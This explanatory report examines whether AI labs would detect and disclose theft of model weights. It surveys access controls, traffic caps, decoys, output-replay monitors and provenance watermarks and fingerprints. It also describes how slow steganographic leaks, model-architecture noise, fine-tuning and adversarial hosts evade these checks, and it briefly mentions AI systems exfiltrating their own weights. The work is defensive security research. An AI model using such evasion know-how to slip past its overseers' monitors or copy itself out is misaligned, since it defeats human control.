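# Would AI labs detect and disclose a theft of their model weights?

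## What a theft of model weights is, and the steps from theft to disclosure

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system close to the limit of what the technology can currently do, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers, or simply labs. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that together determine how it turns a question into an answer. When training ends, the lab has a set of files containing the weights. Anyone who has these files and suitable computers can run the model.

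A theft of model weights is the unauthorised copying of the weight files out of the lab's systems. Security specialists call such copying exfiltration, whatever the data.

The weights are worth stealing because they hold most of what the lab paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that much later work builds on, says training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for a model of that generation. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

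### How large the files are and where copies sit

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research centre, called exfiltrating that much data "non-trivial but possible".

The exact size of at least one strong model is public, because its developer gives the weights away. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in a download of 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, and it fits on a portable drive. Kimi K3 is a fair comparison because it scored close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks, according to The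 Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Closed models may be much larger. Thompson cites an outside estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At Kimi K3's storage per parameter, that range runs from under 2 terabytes to about 16. Larger files take a thief longer to send out over a network, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate that compression could cut the transfer from months to days.

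A lab keeps its weights in several places. RAND lists five settings that need protection: the training of the model, research on the trained model, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The weights are therefore on training clusters, on the computers researchers use to modify and test the model, and on inference servers, which produce the answers users see. Many of these machines may belong to a cloud provider. Copies can also end up on staff computers. Even for a modest level of security, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off local devices, which suggests that some organisations do not already do this. RAND identifies extra copies with weaker protection as one route to theft, because a thief can take the weights from such a copy even if the others are well protected.

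A thief copies the weights, so the originals stay in all of these places and the model keeps serving customers. Copying requires reading the file, but that isn't suspicious in itself, since an inference server has to load the weights to work. The lab therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a log entry or an odd pattern of outgoing traffic, or on whatever the thief later does with the copy.

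### Four events that people confuse

News reports and politicians use "model theft" for several different things, which differ in what the outsider obtains and in what the lab can see.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains a permanent working copy of the model. The lab cannot switch off the copy, monitor how the thief uses it, or keep its safeguards in place.

A thief who steals algorithmic secrets gets the unpublished methods, code and research results that labs use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, covers much the same ground under the name "algorithmic insights", defined as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. A secret may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, or a trick that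 can be explained in a few sentences. A researcher can reveal a small secret in person or by phone, or remember it after moving to another employer, and no security system logs that. Stolen weights can be used immediately but amount to one model, which will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

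One theft can involve both weights and secrets. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short overview of attackers' motives, argues that weights alone reveal the architecture but little else about how a lab built the model, and that an intruder who reached the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well. If so, a lab that confirms one loss has good reason to look for the other.

Distillation is training one model on another model's answers. An outsider can do this by opening accounts with a lab's service, sending many prompts and using the replies as training data. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill a lab's models against its terms of service. Three US security agencies say six China-based firms did this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale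 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Even then, distillation is not theft of weights, because the distiller never reaches the files. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that nobody breaks into the developer's systems and that the model remains a black box to the distiller, who receives the kind of output a legitimate customer could get. The result is a different model with different weights. Toner adds that distillation can only be one part of a larger training effort and cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still regards distillation as a strategic weakness because it gets around the defences that labs have built for their weights.

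Distillation and theft of weights are not completely distinct. RAND's 2024 report counts distillation among the ways to attack weights, because it covers "mimicry" as well as copying. Brown and colleagues recount that researchers have also recovered the exact final layer of a commercial model through its public interface alone, which is closer to real copying, though of only a small part of the model. The distinction still matters a great deal for detection, because every prompt and answer in a distillation campaign passes through the lab's own service, so the lab can search its customer records afterwards. Catching distillers is therefore weak evidence that a lab would catch someone copying the files.

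The last of the four is unauthorised use without copying. Someone runs the model on the lab's own servers with a stolen password, another customer's access key or a false identity, and gets only its answers. This can overlap with distillation, since a distiller may use fake accounts. Sokhansanj distinguishes the two legally, noting that a breach of the terms of service is generally not computer crime in the United States, whereas getting around a block on access may be. The lab can stop unauthorised use by closing the account or replacing the key, but it has no such remedy once weights are stolen.

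### Who might steal weights

The likely thieves are insiders, criminals, rival companies and states. An insider may already have permission to access the weights. Criminals want something to sell, or a model without safeguards to use in further crimes. A rival company would save time and training costs. Banerjee thinks a state's best reason to steal weights is to get early access to an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee also mentions activists who would publish the weights on principle, and AI systems that could copy their own weights out of the lab.

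RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted defences into five security levels according to the attacker that each should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers who attack targets at random.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders.
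- SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level includes the measures of all lower levels. The scheme covers insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Work on that level has since moved on to detailed requirements, and a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026.

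Whether a theft becomes known also depends on who the thief is. An activist who posts the weights online reveals the theft by doing so. A state has strong reasons to keep quiet, since exposure would harm it diplomatically and push labs to tighten their security, which might block a second attempt. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their statements are based on recollection rather than a count and cover targets of all kinds, but they are a good reason not to conclude that thefts are rare because few are public.

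### The steps from theft to disclosure

Between the copying of the files and a public statement lie several steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

1. Theft: someone copies the weights out.
2. First sign: a trace reaches somebody who could act on it, for example an automatic alert, a strange log entry or a tip from outside.
3. Detection: staff follow up the sign and conclude that someone took data. Many signs end as false alarms, and some real ones end up in the same pile.
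4. Confirmation: investigators establish what the intruder took. This can fail even after a good detection, if the logs are incomplete or the thief has deleted them.
5. Escalation: the finding reaches the executives who can decide what to do about it.
6. Notification: the lab reports to an authority or to an affected party, such as a business partner. The report may stay confidential.
7. Disclosure: the lab tells the public.

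The steps usually happen in this order, but the order can vary. Executives may hear of a serious alert long before anyone has confirmed a loss, and a lab can publicly disclose a theft without notifying anyone first.

For a rough estimate, three probabilities are enough:

P(lab discloses) = P(detect) × P(confirm, given detection) × P(disclose, given confirmation)

The first factor covers the first sign, and the last covers escalation. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a lab has a 50% chance of detecting a theft, an 80% chance of then confirming that weights were taken, and a 40% chance of then telling the public. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. The example is meant mainly to show how the factors limit each other. A law that made disclosure certain after every confirmed theft would raise the result only to 40%, because the lab would never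 confirm the other 60% of thefts.

The formula's chance of detection needs a time limit, since the chance of noticing a theft within a month may be far lower than within five years. An average can also hide large differences between thieves. Suppose that half of all thefts are clumsy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are skilled, with a 10% chance. Average detection is still 50% and the lab still discloses 16% of thefts, but nine out of ten disclosed cases are now clumsy ones, so the public would badly overestimate the share of thieves who are clumsy. The formula also leaves out labs that disclose a suspected theft without confirming it, so it may slightly underestimate disclosure.

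Outsiders provide a separate route. A journalist, a former employee or a government may reveal a theft that the lab has missed or kept quiet, and so may the thief. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recall: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both became known because copies turned up online. The chance that the public learns of a theft by either route is:

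P(public learns) = P(lab discloses) + P(lab does not disclose) × P(outsider reveals, given that the lab does not)

If outsiders reveal one in ten of the thefts that the lab does not disclose, again an invented figure, the total rises from 16% to about 24%. Outsiders can also act earlier, as when the police or a customer privately warns the lab of a theft. Specialists call this external notification, and it counts towards detection.

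Silence after a theft harms people outside the lab. Other labs may face the same intruder, using the same methods, and lose the chance to check their own systems. Governments cannot investigate a theft or prepare for its effects if they do not know about it, and Toner told the Senate that they already have little visibility into frontier development. In the same month, two US senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*). A confidential notification could meet most of the needs of other labs and governments. But the people whom a thief might defraud or attack with a copy of the model without safeguards have no confidential channel, so they would have to learn of the danger from a public statement or a government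 warning.

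## Detecting weights while they are being copied out

A lab that notices a theft while the weights are still being copied out can stop the transfer, but once the copying is finished, it can only investigate and limit the damage.

Anthropic has published a good deal about its tools for detecting weights being copied out. With the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include more than 100 security controls. These cover an attack from the first break-in to the removal of the weights, and mainly target sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve these protections but cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

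METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not run the same alarms as Anthropic. A published policy also cannot show how well an alarm works, and labs have good reasons to keep the details from attackers. Anthropic (2026) removes some passages from its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for this reason, and shows the full version only to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that oversees the company.

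### Inventories, access logs and approvals

A security team first needs a list of every copy of the weights, because it cannot watch a copy it does not know about. That includes the released model, backups, experimental copies and checkpoints (versions the lab saves during training). Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest a tamper-evident ledger with an entry for each checkpoint. Whenever a server loads a model, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and looks for it in the ledger. If the fingerprint is missing, either someone has altered the file or the ledger is incomplete.

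An inventory can reveal a copy of the weights in the wrong place, but it can't detect copying in progress or a copy that has already left the lab. Labs can also create copies unintentionally. Rinberg and colleagues describe a fine-tuning job (extra training of a finished model) that writes intermediate weights to a shared folder with loose permissions. If an audit finds an unlisted copy, the inventory has failed, and by then the lab may have no record of who could open that copy.

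The next safeguards are access logs, which record who or what opened each copy, and automatic alerts for unusual reads. Anthropic's page of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) still displays non-binding plans from October 2024 to collect its main security logs in one place and check access to the weights both automatically and by hand. The company said that many of the planned measures were already in place but did not specify which.

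Inference servers routinely read the weights, so an alert has to be triggered by something more unusual, such as access by an account that has never opened the file before or by a program that isn't involved in serving the model. These alerts miss an intruder who uses a program with legitimate access, and logs can't be trusted if the intruder can edit them. When a theft goes undetected, the records may have a gap, or the access may have been logged but nobody looked at the entry, or an analyst may have mistaken the alert for a false alarm.

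The volume of logs is part of the problem, and Anthropic wants AI to read more of them. One goal in the roadmap is to keep complete central records of all critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, which Anthropic takes to include its own AI models. This was still a goal in October 2026, so the company presumably did not consider its records complete then.

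Labs can also require two people to approve any access to the weights, a control Anthropic announced in 2025. In the 2024 plans, an employee would have to confirm the request on a hardware security device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval to receive temporary access. Approvals are mainly meant to prevent theft, but they also help detect it, because the team can compare every read in the access log with the approved requests. A read by a person without a matching request is a strong warning sign.

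Two employees working together can defeat this control, and so can one employee who obtains access legitimately and then misuses it. It also doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an inference server, because the weights are already there. If approvers almost never question a request, the control has probably become a formality.

### Caps on outgoing traffic

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice than the theft of a few documents. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights, a control it described as more specific to model weights than its others. When unusual traffic suggests a theft, the security systems can block it. In 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even an attacker who had "otherwise significantly compromised" its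 systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. To introduce the limits, the company also had to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its detection in general.

Brown and colleagues likewise recommend limiting uploads to the minimum that customers need. They point out that inference servers do a single, predictable job, which makes anomalies easier to spot than on an ordinary network. But the load on these servers varies a lot, so normal fluctuations could hide an intruder's activity.

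A cap on outbound network traffic misses any theft that stays under it or uses another route, such as a portable drive. If the team sets the cap far above normal traffic, it never triggers, and the lab may mistake this for evidence that its weights are safe.

The lab also cannot lower the cap below what its customers use, which depends heavily on the service. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. Adding images, half an hour of voice and half an hour of video raises this to more than a gigabyte, almost 40,000 times as much. They therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from the systems that put together and send the media, so that the servers with the weights need to send out only text.

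### How long a slow theft takes, and whether it escapes notice

Even under a tight cap, an intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers. Hiding data inside innocent-looking data is known as steganography. The time this takes depends on three numbers:

T = M / (B × s)

M is the size of the model, B is the outgoing traffic per day, and s is the share of that traffic that can carry hidden data. Take a model of 1 TB and a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. If the thief could use all of the traffic, the theft would take about a day. If only 0.5% of the traffic can carry hidden data, 5 GB leave each day and the theft takes 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues use this example and put the result at more than 200 days, because they estimate the share at under 0.5%. (Their introduction has "1000Gb" of traffic, which would normally mean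 gigabits, but the one-day figure is correct only for gigabytes.)

With the same traffic and the same share, copying out the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take 312 days, and a 16 TB model would take almost nine years. With ten times the traffic, each theft would take a tenth as long. Compression also shortens a theft. But the calculation assumes the worst case for the lab, in which the thief can use every answer the service sends.

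Slowing down a theft helps the lab. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that last days or weeks and give the security team a chance to intervene, and leaks that last months or years, by the end of which the model may have lost its value. The model loses value whether or not the lab notices the theft, but the security team has to detect the theft to intervene. Brown and colleagues use a simple model of detection in which the lab has a fixed probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, so a theft lasting T days escapes notice with probability (1−p)^T.

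| Daily chance of detection (p) | Escapes notice: 1 day | 10 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | under 0.01% |

If the daily chance of detection is 1%, slowing the theft from one day to 200 reduces the thief's chance of escaping notice from 99% to 13%. At 0.1%, the value that Brown and colleagues use, the same delay reduces it only to 82%. They assumed this value rather than measuring it, and they call it "highly situational".

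The bigger weakness is the assumption that p stays constant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for how more activity by the attacker might raise the rate of detection. This matters because a slow theft moves less data each day. Suppose that p is proportional to the daily volume, and that the one-day theft has a 1% chance of detection. The 200-day theft then has only a 0.005% chance of detection per day, and its chance of escaping notice throughout is 0.99995^200, or 99%, the same as for the one-day theft. In that case the delay gives the model time to age but does not improve detection.

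The model also treats each day's chance of detection as independent, but an alarm that misses a method on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday. If half of all thieves use a method with a 2% daily chance of detection and the other half use one the lab cannot detect, the average chance on the first day is still 1%. After 200 days, however, 51% of the thieves remain undetected, compared with 13% in the simple model.

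But p can also rise during the theft if analysts piece together signs that meant little on their own, or if the lab installs a better alarm. Based on the arithmetic, I think 13% is too optimistic for a lab that relies on traffic volume alone.

A lab is likely to detect a slow theft only if it also has checks that work when very little data leaves per day.

### Decoy files

Decoys are one such check, since they do not depend on how much a thief takes. Anthropic's 2024 plans include honeypots (traps for intruders), including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake weight file, so false alarms should be rare and the team can investigate every read.

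A decoy won't catch anyone who knows which files are real, and that may include many insiders. It also won't catch an intruder who stays on an inference server and never searches the storage systems. An untouched decoy therefore doesn't prove that there is no intruder. A lab can learn more by staging attacks on itself, and the same plans include outside testers who simulate insider threats and other sophisticated attacks.

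### Checking the model's answers by replaying them

The remaining tool examines the answers themselves. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers, or for text to which a language model would assign a low probability, but they catch only crude attempts. Rinberg and colleagues propose a much stricter check called inference verification.

It relies on how a language model writes. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one token with the help of pseudorandom numbers, which it derives from a starting value called the seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, it should pick the same tokens again. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of these picks, and a replay can expose the changes. The check has five steps:

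1. The lab logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate, trusted server draws a random sample of these records, which the intruder must not be able to predict.
3. The trusted server runs the prompt and the answer through a clean copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position at once and costs much less than generating the answer again.
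4. Using the recorded seed, the trusted server works out which token the software should have picked at each position, and scores how plausible the token in the actual answer is.
5. If the differences exceed a threshold, the security team investigates.

A check for hidden data can sample fairly few messages. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The check must still recognise that message as suspicious, which is harder.

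Detection is harder because replaying a request may not reproduce the original output exactly, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree. At about 95% of the points in the tree, the text continued in only one way. For a small Llama model on a system under their own control, the figure was 99.8%.

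The verifier has to tolerate these harmless differences, which leaves some room for hidden data. A token carries no hidden information if it is the only one the verifier would accept at that position, but a choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three. In general, a choice among n acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits. Adding this up over all positions gives an upper limit that applies to every method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, so the researchers did not have to guess which method an attacker would try.

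They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The test used 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the information the answers could carry. The traffic calculation uses this 0.5% figure, which corresponds to a slowdown of more than 200 times.

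The rate of false alarms is less clear. The abstract has a figure below 1%, while the introduction has 0.01%. The results section has no single rate, but it shows that a stricter threshold leaves less room for hidden data and flags more honest tokens. The researchers also report there that their main score rated about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model as maximally suspicious, and that they added a second signal to reduce this problem. At a rate of 0.1%, 39% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token if the flags occurred independently.

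The limit on hidden data also holds only if the lab can trust the verification server and the logs, the intruder cannot influence the seeds, and there is no other way out of the server. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Depending on the version a lab uses, the verifier might have to accept more tokens, which would leave more room for hidden data.

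### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each lab to decide how to combine the scores into an alarm. That is hard because a patient intruder leaves little evidence in any one answer, but an alarm that reacts to every small oddity will soon go off on legitimate traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose a solution in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr works at Anthropic and is also an author of the earlier paper.

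For each answer, the monitor records whether any token differs from the replay and how far ahead the expected token was at that position. A difference is probably a rounding effect if the top candidates were nearly tied, but it is harder to explain if one was clearly ahead. The distinction is necessary because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one difference.

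Before monitoring starts, the lab measures how often such differences occur in honest traffic. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a factor that can be above 1 only if the answer contains a difference of the relevant kind. It keeps a separate score for each of seven definitions of "clearly ahead" and averages the seven scores.

The researchers set the alarm to go off when the score reaches 200. In honest traffic the score has no tendency to grow, so by a theorem from probability theory, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that the lab underestimated the normal rate of differences, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds however long the monitor runs, provided that the traffic and the system stay as they were during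 the initial measurement.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models against two kinds of attacker, one who knows the seed and one who does not. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing at random from a pool of 250 test answers.

| Model | No seed: median answers until alarm | With seed, lowest leak rate: streams with an alarm | With seed, highest leak rate: streams with an alarm |
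|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught the less informed attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. Against the better informed attacker, it missed almost everything at the lowest leak rate. At the highest rate, it succeeded on two models and failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are both mixture-of-experts models, meaning they use only part of their network for each token. Their honest answers contained more of the differences that are hard to explain, so the attack stood out less. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. Many of the largest models have this design, so more mixture-of-experts models would be worth testing.

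The leaks that the monitor missed were very slow, at most about 0.03 bits per token in the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would leak a little under 1 GB a day. Stealing a 1 TB model would take almost three years, and the model would be old by then. But the researchers note that a thief could still steal small secrets at such rates, and some algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences.

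For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier token-by-token rule, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on at least 98% of honest streams and never caught the less informed attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended such an alarm, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it suggests that single tokens are a poor trigger.

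These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. The 1,000 streams for each setting all draw on the same 250 answers, so they are not independent. The test system handled one request at a time, whereas a real service handles a changing number at once. That variation is a major cause of rounding differences, so honest traffic would probably be noisier in practice. The lab also needs to take its baseline measurement while it knows the server is clean, and it may have to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, the hardware or the software.

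In October 2026, Anthropic reported a similar prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. During this work, Anthropic also began signing all the tokens that pass through its internal systems, which has so far caught one very rare, harmless fault. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed projects, describes the purpose of the check as revealing whether an intruder has modified a model after training. A strict enough check might also expose stolen weights hidden in the answers.

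### Thefts that bypass the answers

Output checks can only detect weights that leave through the model's responses to customers. An employee with valid credentials could instead copy a complete checkpoint to outside storage, or a thief could take a backup. Rinberg and colleagues list both routes and say their method is not enough on its own. They also recommend more traditional measures, such as short-lived credentials, a block on copies to personal storage, encrypted backups, and a log of every time someone restores one. The encryption keys then need as much protection as the weights, because a key is far too small for a traffic cap to stop.

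Detecting insiders therefore depends mainly on access logs and approvals, and on someone following up what they show. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded from its scope only insiders who were both sophisticated and controlled by a state. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope to exclude insiders who were either. It said that month that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, and in October 2026 it added the physical security of its data centres to its goals for July 2027.

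## Recognising a stolen model after it has left

A lab that missed the theft may still come across its model in someone else's hands. What it can prove then depends on its access to the suspect model. If it has the model's weight files, it can compare them directly with its own. If it can reach the model only through a chatbot or a programming interface, it has to send prompts and study the answers. Sometimes it has only text that the suspect model may have written.

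### Watermarks in the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets the lab prove where a copy came from. The lab makes tiny changes to weights at secret positions, and the pattern of changes encodes a message. Each copy can carry a different message, so the lab can tell which copy the thief took.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark of this kind. Their 128-bit message recorded the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. They added an error-correcting code, which can recover the message if some bits are damaged, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in a single layer. They used one batch of text to estimate the direction in which further training would push that layer, and kept the mark at right angles to it so that training would be less likely to overwrite the mark. The computation took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, with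 the weights and data already loaded.

After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message. The chance of reading one particular 128-bit message out of an unmarked model by coincidence is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

A thief could easily train the model for much longer, though. In the same paper, restoring a small model after heavy compression takes 1 billion tokens of training, over 800 times as much as the watermark was tested against. The experiment also didn't test the watermark against compression or deliberate attempts to remove it. The owner needs the suspect's weight files to read the watermark, and a thief who only sells the model's answers never hands those files over.

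Brown and colleagues had less success with two defences meant to hinder the theft itself. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also tried rotating the weights mathematically at intervals so that pieces leaked at different times would not fit together, but an attacker can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form. Relearning a whole model from such pieces still looked much harder than recovering one layer.

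te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, describe a watermark that the owner can read from published text alone. It works on mixture-of-experts models. The lab secretly picks a few of the experts, the sub-networks among which such a model divides its tokens, and trains them to favour tokens from a secret list. To test a suspect text, it runs the text through its own copy of the model, finds the places where those experts were active, and counts how often the next token is on the list.

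On eight models, this method caught 92.5% of watermarked texts on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, detection fell to 60–66%. The watermark lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 14%. A lab that competes on quality may not accept that increase.

### Secret trigger phrases

A lab can also train its model to answer a secret phrase with a fixed, improbable reply, and later send the phrase to a suspect service. Banerjee suggests this as a way to expose a state that offered a stolen model to the public. The test requires only the ability to send prompts. Getting the expected reply is strong evidence that the service runs the lab's model, because an unrelated model is unlikely to produce it by accident, but a different reply does little to rule that out.

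Ordinary fine-tuning can remove the phrase even if the thief doesn't know it exists. *KinGuard* (2026) reports tests in which marked models went through two rounds of training on public collections of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The training erased the Chain&Hash mark entirely and made another scheme's mark unreliable. KinGuard's method, which embeds the mark as knowledge instead of fixed pairs of phrase and reply, held up better.

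A stolen model is harder to recognise when the thief expects a test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten prompt-based fingerprinting schemes as a hostile host would. They defeated eight completely and the other two on 94% and 65% of the test prompts.

### Fingerprints that arise in training

Watermarks and trigger phrases help only if the lab added them before the theft. A statistical fingerprint doesn't have to be added, because it consists of traces that training leaves in any model, but the lab needs the original model to compare with the suspected copy.

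The most reliable fingerprints come from comparing weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units, whose order depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, units tend to pair with those in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the two models had started independently.

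"Independence Tests for Language Models" describes a test that compares two models' weights to determine whether they were trained independently. Among 210 pairs of public models, it identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the original training budget. A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't affect its answers. A second test still works after shuffling, and even after layers are retrained, but unlike the first it doesn't give exact p-values.

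Such comparisons can be made without downloading the whole model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 public models, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it produced no false matches in 107 pairings of unrelated models.

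Traces of a model's random starting values can also survive in its weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), DePue recovered such traces from published weights to find out which chips the developers had used. The strongest matches for six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma (standard deviations above random variation), whereas chance would produce about 8. Two Kimi models shared a seed, the number used to generate the starting values. DePue was not studying theft, but a stolen copy should carry traces of the original's seed too.

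Without access to the suspect model's weights, the owner has to rely on its answers, and the error rates rise. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) chooses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. Across 770 pairs of public models, this identified 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Four older methods identified 7–19% on the same pairs. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the result as the sole basis for an accusation.

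An earlier test, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), measures how often a suspect model chooses the same next token as the model it may derive from. It compares this with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. The test can miss a relationship if the model has been heavily fine-tuned.

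A lab also knows the order in which its model saw the training data, which outsiders usually don't. Models remember recent examples slightly better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests whether a suspect model also remembers examples better the later they came in the original's training. Across over 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Two other versions of the test need only text from the suspect. One works with a few hundred tokens, but the lab must repeat the last part of its training run several times with the data reshuffled. The other requires no retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

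Prompt-based tests can also fail because a model imitates the conversation it is in. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers who secretly swap one model for another partway through a conversation. A text classifier's detection score for the substitute fell from 0.97 to 0.72, and some other tests flagged models that had not been swapped in long conversations up to 100% of the time. Tian's remedy, giving the original model the same conversation and comparing the replies, reduced false alarms to 5.6% and caught 81% of the swaps after four turns.

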